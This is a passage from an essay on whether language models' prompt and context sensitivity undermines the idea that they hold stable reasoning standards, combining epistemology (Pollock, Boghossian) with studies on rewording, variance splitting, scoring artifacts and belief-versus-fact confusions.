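# Prompt and context sensitivity as a challenge to stable reasoning standards in language models

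## What a reasoning standard is, and why changing answers threaten it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer the same question differently when a user rewords it. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, meaning that the output changes with details of the prompt that should make no difference to the correct answer. This is a nuisance for anyone who relies on a model's judgment, and it bears on the philosophical question of whether such a system has standards of reasoning at all.

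In one insurance dispute, Steve's car policy covers damage to the car and to "car accessories" while they are in or on the car. A minor accident damages the GPS unit in his car, and he files a claim. The outcome depends on whether ordinary English speakers would call the unit an accessory. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put this case and 137 similar ones to 14 models with freely downloadable weights and to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They asked each question in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no?" and another "no or yes?". Others put the question in the negative, asked whether the model agreed with a statement, or offered the two verdicts as options A and B and then swapped them. The facts and the policy in each case stayed the same, but small changes in the form of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion.

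Most of these models are now old or small, and some of the wordings are awkward (one asks whether the model disagrees that the policyholder is not covered). The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would change its answer after a natural rewording. But even one such change is enough to raise the puzzle. If a claims clerk paid for accessories when the form ended "yes or no" and refused when it ended "no or yes", we would doubt that the clerk was applying any standard to accessories, strict or lenient.

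### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), training adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Treating tokens as whole words keeps the arithmetic simple.

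The input to the function is the context: all the text the model has before it when it produces its next word, including the developer's instructions, any examples and the earlier turns of the conversation. From the context the model computes a score *z* for every word in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{word } i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

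*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the words. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation for the next word.

Suppose the vocabulary had just three words, and for Steve's question the model scored "yes" at 2, "no" at 1 and "unclear" at 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the middle row below.

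| Temperature | "yes" | "no" | "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At temperature 1, then, the model will answer "no" to the same prompt about one time in four. This is sampling variation, which comes only from the random draw. Prompt sensitivity comes from changes in the scores. If a new wording raised the score for "no" from 1 to 2.5, its probability would rise from 0.245 to 0.592, and "no" would be the most likely answer at any temperature. A very small change in the scores can also reverse the most likely answer. If "yes" starts at 2.0 and "no" at 1.9, adding 0.2 to "no" makes it the most likely answer, though its probability rises only from 0.44 to 0.49.

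A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so the function from contexts to probabilities is stable. The answer the model tends to give on a particular body of evidence still varies with the wording, because the function takes the wording as input along with the evidence.

We cannot conclude that a language model is unable to have standards just because it was trained to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, which means treating the task a system was trained on as a full description of what it does.

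### Rules for belief

A reasoning standard is a rule for forming or revising beliefs that a reasoner can follow or break, such as a rule about how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. Philosophers call such rules epistemic norms. Boghossian (2008) gives several examples in *Epistemic Rules*. Under one, if it looks to you as though something is so, you may believe it unless you have reason not to. Under another, if you have observed sufficiently many Fs and all of them were Gs, you may believe that all Fs are Gs. Two people can share this second rule and still disagree about whether ten cases are "sufficiently many".

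Hardly anyone consults such rules while thinking, and Pollock (1987), in *Epistemic Norms*, argued that nobody could always do so. To apply a written rule, you must first have justified beliefs about what the rule is and whether your case falls under it. Those beliefs would require further rules, and so on without end. Pollock proposed that we follow norms through know-how instead, as we do when riding a bicycle. A learner is told to turn the handlebars right when the bicycle leans right. With practice, the rider does this without thinking about the norm, but it still governs the riding. "Reasoning is more like riding a bicycle than being in the navy," Pollock wrote, since naval officers look things up in regulations. *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge*, the textbook that Pollock later revised with Joseph Cruz, takes the same view. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism*,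 quotes its definition of epistemic norms as rules describing when it is "epistemically permissible" to hold a belief.

This account suits language models fairly well, since a model can have norms without looking them up. It also allows a reasoner to have a standard without meeting it in every answer. Pollock describes wondering whether a friend who had driven off towards a snowstorm had taken a coat. He caught himself thinking that she must have, though he had no reason to think so, and he says that we know better than to indulge in wishful thinking even as we do it. In a later chapter, *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, he contrasts norms, which a thinker can violate, with laws that would rigidly govern thought.

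### Conforming, being disposed, being answerable

To conform to a rule is to behave as it requires. Conforming to some rule or other is easy because, as Boghossian points out, any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules. If a model correctly answers "yes" to twenty questions about accessories, and every question ends "yes or no?", its answers conform to a sensible rule about accessories, but they conform equally well to the rule of repeating whichever answer the question mentions first.

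A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when certain conditions hold, whether or not they ever do. Dispositions also cover cases nobody has tried, so they can distinguish the two rules that the twenty answers could not. If the ending changes to "no or yes?", a model disposed to follow the rule about accessories will answer as it did before.

A person can be answerable to a rule without having any tendency to follow it. Boghossian describes Nora, who bets all her money on 36 at roulette because of a hunch. We can criticise her belief as irrational even if she isn't following any rule. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, apply this idea to machines. An irrational system breaks norms that apply to it, whereas a toaster is arational because no norms of reasoning apply to it. They argue that a model trained only to predict text is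 generally arational too, because the function of its internal states is to capture the training text, which is full of contradictions. They think further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of what those states are for, and that the model then ought to be consistent.

So a model might be answerable to a standard that it does not have. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, we may fault such a model for giving Steve two answers, whether or not it has a standard of its own for what counts as an accessory. The challenge from prompt sensitivity concerns the disposition.

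### The argument

The challenge runs as follows.

1. To have a reasoning standard is at least to have a stable disposition to form and revise beliefs in line with it.
2. The dispositions of language models shift with features of the context that give no reason to shift.
3. So language models have no reasoning standards, or have them only relative to contexts.

Premise 1 is a philosophical claim that no experiment on models could establish. Boghossian thinks that following a rule takes much more than a disposition. The reasoner must accept the rule, and this acceptance must explain the behaviour and make sense of it as something done for a reason. A calculator that adds meets the demand for explanation but does not act for reasons. He gives three objections to equating acceptance with a disposition. First, people make slips, so their dispositions don't match any rule exactly. Second, a rule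 such as modus ponens, which licenses the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", covers infinitely many propositions, most of them too long for anyone to grasp. Third, accepting a rule should explain why someone is disposed to draw a conclusion, and a disposition cannot explain itself. Broome (2012) replied that following a rule is acting on a disposition, but a more complex one than Boghossian had considered.

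Most of this dispute doesn't affect Premise 1, which is only the claim that a disposition is necessary. The point about slips does affect it. If a reasoner can hold to a rule and still misapply it, a defender of language models can call the flipped verdicts slips. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from its performance on a given occasion. This is a fair defense, but a slip is a departure from some steady pattern, so the defender must give evidence of that pattern.

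The function inside a model is stable, as we saw, so a critic who complains of shifting dispositions must be using "stable" in a narrower sense. The complaint is that the model does not consistently treat the same evidence the same way when the wording changes.

### Changes that give a reason and changes that do not

Premise 2 is mostly a matter for experiment, but it also depends on a judgment about which changes in context are reasons to change a verdict. A change is a reason if it bears on whether the claim is true or on how much evidence the claim requires. New evidence is therefore a reason, and so, arguably, are higher stakes. It is reasonable to want more evidence that a drug is safe than that a sweet tastes of lemon, even though the stakes are not themselves evidence about the drug. Reordering the answer options or replacing a word with a synonym is not a reason. Negating a question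 should change the model's answer but not its verdict. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether Steve is covered should answer "no" when asked whether he is *not* covered, so a fair test has to compare verdicts rather than words.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) compares the two kinds of change, using cases from the European Court of Human Rights and six small open models. Rewording the question, with the facts and the legal authority unchanged, altered between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the authority altered between 31.0% and 58.6%. Authority is a reason in law, so the models were right to respond to it more than to wording, but they still responded to wording quite a lot.

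Some changes to a prompt are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant to the answer. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of nine open models in law, medicine, finance and robotics, separates a slanted question from a neutral question with a slanted premise in front of it. The slanted question adds no information about the case, but the premise might, so a reader who gives it some weight is not obviously making a mistake. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, include questions of the form "My doctor says X will work for Y. What do you think?", where the doctor's opinion is surely some evidence. Their test avoids this problem because they scored each answer on which way it said a fixed set of clinical-trial abstracts pointed, and a doctor's opinion can't change what the abstracts report.

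The same study shows why premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked about a treatment once positively ("Does X work for Y?") and once negatively ("Does X not work for Y?"), the two answers agreed 72.0% of the time. When they asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. So about 24 of the 28 disagreements in every hundred reworded pairs would have occurred without any rewording.

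*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models judge customer-support dialogues by written rules. In 36 cases, a client met the condition for an exception but said so only indirectly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading in 78% of its verdicts when the rules were in Korean and in 65% when they were in English. Chance is a less likely explanation here, because the model's verdicts on repeats of an identical request were nearly unanimous, with an agreement score of 0.97 out of a possible 1. The language seems to have changed how strictly the model read the rules, though 36 cases are few and a translated rule may have a slightly different meaning.

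Changing a prompt does not always change a model's answers much. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5 classified 299 conversations under two versions of its instructions, one of which told it to reason before choosing a label. It gave 275 of the conversations the same label under both versions.

A model's internal judgment may stay the same even when its verdict really changes. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compares the verdict a model states in its reply with the judgment read from its internal activity. Negating the question or reversing the meaning of the answer labels made the stated verdicts much less accurate but barely changed the internal reading. If that holds widely, premise 2 is true of what models say but doubtful for the judgments behind their replies.

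Even if both premises are true, the conclusion leaves open whether a model has no standards or has standards relative to a context. The answer depends partly on what it takes to attribute a standard to anything. Denying standards altogether may have implications that are hard to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, an argument that there is no fact about which rule an agent follows may also show that there is no fact about what the agent's thoughts mean.

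*Pollockian Quasi-Internalism* reports Pollock's view that the norms for reasoning with a concept make it the concept it is, so people who reason by different norms have different concepts. A model with relative standards, following one norm under "yes or no" and another under "no or yes", would then have two concepts of an accessory and would switch between them according to the order of two words. That is very hard to believe, so anyone who accepts Pollock's theory has reason to look for a single norm underlying the changing answers before concluding that there are two.

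## How to measure dependence on the prompt and separate it from chance

If a model counts a GPS unit as a car accessory under one wording of a question but not under another, the difference may come from the wording or from random sampling. One pair of answers isn't enough to determine which. An experimenter has to write several equivalent prompts, put each to the model many times and score all the answers in the same way. The variation among answers to the same prompt shows how much chance contributes, and any additional variation between prompts comes from the wording.

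Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a model can answer the same question repeatedly and independently. This experiment is hard to run on people because they remember their earlier answers.

### Prompts that ask the same thing

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to check that their paraphrases were equivalent to the original questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions about facts and mathematics, and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, because it would barely test the effect of rewording. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged that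 the two questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

A looser test is common. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change as meaning-preserving if it keeps the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy but too loose for measuring standards. They count added personas and emotional phrases as meaning-preserving, but a phrase about how important the answer is could give the model a reason to require more evidence without changing the correct answer.

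Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets a stricter standard, under which equivalent prompts must share the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. A version of Steve's question that ends "yes or no?" and a version with options A and B therefore belong to different tests. The format still shouldn't change a model's verdict, but it makes sense to analyse the two versions separately, because a model that goes wrong only when the options have letters has a narrower problem than one that goes wrong whenever anything changes.

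### Splitting the variance

Suppose an experimenter asks a model Steve's question in four equivalent wordings, ten times each, and scores "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If a wording negates the question, the scoring is reversed, so that 1 always means that Steve is covered. Variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, measures how spread out they are. For scores of 0 and 1 it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of 1s. It is 0 when all the answers agree and highest, at 0.25, when they divide evenly.

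A standard result, the law of total variance, splits the variance of all the answers into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{w=1}^{J} p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{within wordings}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{w=1}^{J} (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

Here *J* is the number of wordings, *p<sub>w</sub>* is the share of "yes" answers under wording *w*, and *p̄* is the share across all wordings. If four wordings produce 9, 8, 3 and 2 "yes" answers out of 10 each, then *p̄* is 22/40, or 0.55.

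| Wording | Share of "yes" | Variance within the wording | Squared distance from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1225 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.0625 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.0625 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1225 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.155 | 0.0925 |

The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. About 37% of it (0.0925) lies between wordings, and the other 63% (0.155) would appear even if the wording never changed.

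By comparison, a model that always says "yes" to wordings A and B and always says "no" to C and D has almost the same total variance, 0.25, but all of it lies between wordings. This model has a firm verdict for each wording, but its verdicts for A and B contradict those for C and D. A model that said "yes" 55% of the time under every wording would also have a total variance of 0.2475, with none of it between wordings. Giving both answers may be a fair response to a borderline case, or it may mean that the model has no view about accessories. Either way, the model's disposition doesn't change with the wording, so the variation isn't prompt sensitivity and doesn't support the premise that irrelevant features of the context shift a model's dispositions.

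We can also compare pairs of answers, as Yun and colleagues did when they asked about a treatment twice in the same words. In the worked example, two answers disagree 31% of the time on average when the wording is the same and 56% of the time when it differs. An experimenter who measured only the second figure would greatly overestimate the effect of wording, because more than half of that disagreement would occur by chance.

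The size of the between-wording share depends on what the experimenter scores. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples per prompt for each model. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the model produced. Five of the ten prompts were supposed to change the ideas, because they changed the strategy, for example by telling the model to be a highly creative person. Only four were minor variations on the basic prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with spelling mistakes, so the 36% isn't a measure of sensitivity to irrelevant wording.

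### Why a few samples are not enough

An average over a few samples depends partly on chance, which makes the wordings look more different than they are. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for yes/no scores. With *K* samples of each prompt, the variance of the observed averages is the true variance between prompts plus 1/*K* of the variance within prompts.

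The table below treats the shares in the worked example as the model's true probabilities. It gives the expected spread of the observed averages around the true overall rate of 0.55 and compares that spread with the total variance.

| Samples per wording | Apparent variance between wordings | Share of 0.2475 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.248 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.170 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.108 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.094 | 38% |

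With one sample per wording, all the chance variation looks like prompt sensitivity. A model that tossed a fair coin whatever the wording would give at least one "yes" and one "no" across four wordings seven times out of eight. Even ten samples per wording inflate the estimate somewhat. If we had only the counts of 9, 8, 3 and 2, our best estimate of the between-wording share for these four wordings would be a little over 30%, not 37%.

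Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes in the prompt account for roughly half of the variance in most open models' scores and over a quarter in the commercial models' scores (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). They describe these figures as upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once, and a single run cannot separate the effect of the prompt from chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the chance variation, because the program then always takes the most likely next word. Haase and colleagues note that the way graphics chips divide up the arithmetic can still produce different outputs. Messing observes that temperature 0 also hides how close the probabilities of the possible answers were. A rewording that barely changes these probabilities can still flip the most likely answer, and at temperature 0 it looks the same as one that moves "yes" from 99% to 1%. Repeated sampling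 at a normal temperature can distinguish the two.

### The same words ten times

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured only how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. They collected 719 hypotheses from articles in business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true. GPT-3.5, tested in mid-2024, was right all ten times for 66.3% of the hypotheses, and GPT-5 mini, tested in mid-2025, for 72.9%. Both models are now old, and GPT-5 mini was already a small model when it was tested.

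In 2025, 86.8% of the hypotheses got the same answer all ten times, and 13.2% got a mixture. The researchers stress that more than a quarter of the hypotheses got at least one wrong answer, but just over half of those (13.9% of all the hypotheses) got the wrong answer every time, which is error rather than inconsistency.

The same variance split can be applied to hypotheses instead of wordings. GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall, so the total variance in its scores was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Only the 13.2% of hypotheses with mixed results had any variance within them, and that variance could not exceed 0.25 for any one hypothesis, so the within-hypothesis part was at most 0.132 × 0.25 = 0.033. Chance accounts for at most about a fifth of the observed variance. The rest comes from the model being reliably right about some hypotheses and reliably wrong about others.

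Some of that steadiness came from GPT-5 mini answering "true" to nearly everything. When the published research had failed to support a hypothesis, the model correctly answered "false" only 16.4% of the time. A model that answers this way will repeat itself very reliably without weighing any evidence.

How much a model's answers vary from one run to the next also depends on the kind of question. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes two sets of problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set was about small tables of data, and the other was about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, a difference that isn't visible in the average scores.

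### Stable answers that disagree

A model's answers to each of two prompts can be stable across repeated runs but differ between the prompts. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. The evidence of a difference was borderline for 127 genes, and the models had to pick the 20 most likely to be real findings. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0, and each model's choices were nearly identical from run to run.

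Some models produced quite different lists in response to two similar prompts. Claude Opus 4.5's two lists were identical, GPT-5.2's shared 17 of 20 genes, and Gemini 3's shared only 3. Someone who had tested Gemini 3 with only one of these prompts, however many times, would have concluded that its judgment was stable.

The two prompts that Riasat calls semantically equivalent set different rules for weighing evidence. One told the model to use both the size of the difference and the strength of the statistical evidence. The other told it to rank mainly by size and to use the statistical evidence only to break ties. A model that follows instructions should therefore change its list if the two rules favour different genes. Riasat concedes that the difference in emphasis may have shifted the task. Gemini 3 may have been right to change its list, and Claude's identical lists are not clearly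 a success. On another ranking prompt in the same study, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

The experiment shows that stability under one prompt is not evidence of stability across prompts, but we can't use it to measure how sensitive these models are to changes in wording that should make no difference.

### Sensitivity, consistency and the worst case

The variance split suits questions with two answers. For tasks with more categories, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define two other measures. Both start by averaging the model's probabilities for each category over many rewordings of the instructions. If *p̄<sub>c</sub>* is the average probability of category *c*, and there are *C* categories, the sensitivity for a given case is

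$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

This is the entropy of the pooled answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 if every rewording leads to the same category and 1 if the answers spread evenly over all the categories. An experimenter can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

Sensitivity pools answers across wordings, so it mixes the effect of wording with chance. When answers are sampled, a model that says "yes" 9, 8, 3 and 2 times out of 10 under four wordings has a sensitivity of 0.99, and so does a model that says "yes" 55% of the time under every wording. Errica and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using 30 rewordings at temperature 0. The first model would then say "yes" to two wordings and "no" to two, for a sensitivity of 1, while the second would say "yes" to all four, for a sensitivity of 0. However, at temperature 0, a rewording that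 lowers the probability of "yes" from 55% to 45% affects sensitivity as much as one that lowers it from 100% to 0%.

Consistency compares two cases that belong in the same category. If *p̄* and *q̄* are the pooled answers for the two cases, it is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C} |\bar p_c - \bar q_c|$$

Suppose a roof rack and a GPS unit are equally clear examples of accessories, and the model's pooled answer is "yes" 95% of the time for the rack and 55% for the GPS unit. The consistency of the pair is 0.6. Consistency is closer than sensitivity to what we want from a reasoning standard, since applying a standard involves treating like cases alike. But the experimenter must already know which cases are alike. And a model that gave the same answer to everything, as GPT-5 mini nearly did with its hypotheses, would have perfect scores on both measures.

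High sensitivity may reflect unclear instructions rather than the lack of a standard. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a thing or a number. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates. Across 30 rewordings of the instructions, the model put "When did the Hindenberg crash?" in the right category, number, only 17 times. The instructions didn't say where dates belong, and a person sorting the questions might well have been inconsistent too. When the researchers added a sentence saying that questions about dates count as numbers, the model sorted the Hindenberg question correctly 29 times out of 30, and sensitivity fell for all ten questions.

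When questions have known right answers, a stricter measure is worst-case accuracy, which researchers define in two ways. Romanou and colleagues report a model's accuracy under the prompt change that lowers it most. Faghih and colleagues count only the questions that a model gets right under every wording. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of four wordings and misses ten under each wording, but never misses the same question twice. Its worst-case accuracy is 90% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

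The second measure is more relevant here because a standard has to apply to individual cases. Chance can also distort it. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each attempt would get only about 60% of questions right ten times out of ten, even if the wording never changed. Faghih and colleagues therefore used deterministic output. They tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, none newer than 2025, and found that paraphrasing the questions typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst results, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings for about 23% of questions. Most of these reversals cancel out in the average because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

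### When the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from how answers were scored rather than from the models. Many tests use rigid scoring rules. One method searches the reply for an expected pattern, such as a letter in brackets, and marks the reply wrong if the pattern is missing. Another ignores the reply and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. If a different prompt template leads the model to phrase or format a correct answer differently, either method may record an error.

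Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates. They compared rigid scoring with the verdicts of another language model, which read each reply alongside the correct answer. The two methods sometimes gave very different results. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the other model judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. On mathematics questions, where the rigid scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, sensitivity to the template was low under both methods.

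Using a language model as the judge can add variation to the results. When Messing had three models judge whether replies were safe, differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. But judging safety is much harder than checking a reply against a known answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced a Gemini judge with a GPT one on the science questions, the results barely changed.

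So the objection holds against many reports of large swings in average accuracy, but it does much less to show that models give stable verdicts on individual questions. Hua and colleagues' own data contain evidence that they often don't. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates, and for 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Even Gemma 2, whose average hardly moved on the easier science questions, changed between right and wrong on 14% of the ones that people graded. The models always took the most likely next word, so chance explains little of this. The true rate of changed answers may be higher, because a model that chose B under one template and C under another, when the answer was A, would count as consistent.

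## Rewording the question and reordering the answers

Even when Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers, harmless changes to the prompt template turned some right answers into wrong ones. Whether this is evidence against a model having standards depends on why it happens. A rewording that makes the model judge claims more strictly changes its standard, but the standard may stay the same if the rewording only changes the outcome of a close judgment or leads the model to answer a different question.

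### The model as a function

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. After the final layer, the last token's list determines the scores for the next word. The numbers in this list work like coordinates, so each prompt corresponds to a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two prompts with the same meaning usually correspond to different points.

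Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use this picture to explain why rewording matters. They treat the layers above a given hidden state *h* as a smooth function that takes *h* and returns the logarithm of the probability of some next word *y*, such as the letter of the correct answer. If one prompt produces the state *h*<sub>0</sub> and a reworded prompt produces *h*<sub>1</sub>, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent, gives

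$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast the log probability changes as each coordinate of *h* changes. The difference in output is therefore roughly the gradient times the difference between the two internal representations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the representations.

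Suppose the hidden state had only two coordinates and the gradient was (0.5, 0), so that the output depended only on the first coordinate. A rewording that moved the state by (4, 0) would raise the log probability by 2, which multiplies the probability by about 7.4, say from 0.1 to 0.74. A rewording that moved it by (0, 4) would leave the probability unchanged. The upper limit is 2 in both cases because it depends on how far the state moved but not on the direction.

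The account predicts that a model will be insensitive to wording if it moves prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processes them. Liu and Chu found a similar effect in ResNet, an image classifier, where photographs of the same kind of object move closer together through most of the network. When they gave 11 language models multiple-choice questions in 12 templates, versions of the same question moved apart instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between two versions of a question grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to keep the upper limit from rising.

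They also intervened on the models directly by replacing the hidden state at a chosen layer, while a model was processing one version of a question, with the state from another version. The remaining layers then ran as usual. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probability of the correct letter originally differed between versions by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. All 11 models followed the same pattern.

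This confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, which is unsurprising, because giving one prompt's computation the state from another should make the outputs more alike whatever the two prompts are about. The experiment doesn't explain why a model represents two versions of a question differently. The difference between the outputs also never reached zero. Copying everything would have made them identical, so some of the effect must have passed through parts of the computation that weren't copied, presumably the states of earlier words, which later layers can still use.

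Liu and Chu's measure also has the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues described. Some of their templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model for a letter, but others stop after the last option, where a model may well begin with "The correct answer is" whichever option it chooses. Liu and Chu concede that keeping next-word probabilities the same across templates is a lot to ask of a model. They were also surprised to find that, in most models, the template accounted for more of the variation in scores than the question did. This is less surprising if the templates differ mainly in whether they prompt the model to give a letter next.

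Their comparison of different kinds of rewording is more useful. In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A human reader would probably rank these the other way round, since a synonym can change the meaning of a question and a typo rarely does. Typos probably have a larger effect because a misspelt word splits into different tokens. The distance between hidden states is therefore a poor guide to difference in meaning, at least in these models, which have at most 4 billion weights.

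The account describes how much the output can change, but it doesn't predict which answer a rewording will make more likely unless someone first computes the gradient for that prompt. It also covers only the next word, whereas many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer.

### Answering a different question

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that the size of a prompt's effect matters less than its direction. They think a prompt affects what kind of problem the model takes the input to be. The model can treat the same pair of sentences as a search for support or for contradictions, and its answers shift accordingly. Their prompts ask for support or contradictions fairly openly, so they aren't mere rewordings. But a rewording could accidentally have the same effect, and research on how models handle users' beliefs suggests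 that this happens.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested 15 language models, all now old, on prompts in which a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. The right answer is always yes, whether or not the belief is true, but accuracy across the models was 92.1% for true beliefs and 54.4% for false ones. For example, when a user said they believed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine whether the user believed this.

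*Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?*, a study presented at ICML 2026, repeated the test on nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think", "I was told" and "I seriously doubt". The weakness was large for some expressions and small or absent for others. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false beliefs from 51% to 88%. The study concludes that the models had misunderstood the task and were checking whether the claim was true, when the question was only whether the user believed it.

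*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) reports a fuller version with ten open models. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for some of the expressions.

| Expression | Claim true | Claim false | Claim false, told not to fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 86.2 | 48.3 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 83.2 | 33.4 | 62.0 |
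| "am 80% confident" | 79.0 | 57.0 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 54.4 | 69.1 | 80.6 |

The last row is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the models did better on false claims when the verb was "seriously doubt". We'd expect this if they were judging whether the user's attitude was correct, since it's right to doubt a claim only if it's false. If they were simply reluctant to associate a user with a falsehood, they should have done worse on false claims whatever the verb.

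The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 of these passages by strategy, and 43% of them consisted mainly of fact-checking. In one passage, about a user who supposed that the First Crusade set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the land was under Muslim control and concluded that the answer was no. When the claim was false, passages that checked the facts led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other passages. An instruction that required fact-checking lowered accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 37.2% for the four verbs in the top row.

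If the diagnosis is right, Gemma misread questions about what somebody believed as questions about whether a historical claim is true, and applied a sound standard for the latter. The errors would then not show that its standard changed or that it lacked one.

I can see two reasons for caution, though.

The right answer in this test was always "Yes", so any instruction that made a model more agreeable would also raise its score. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to other positions in the list, which ruled out a mere preference for option A, but not a preference for the word "Yes". They leave questions whose right answer is "No", such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", to future work.

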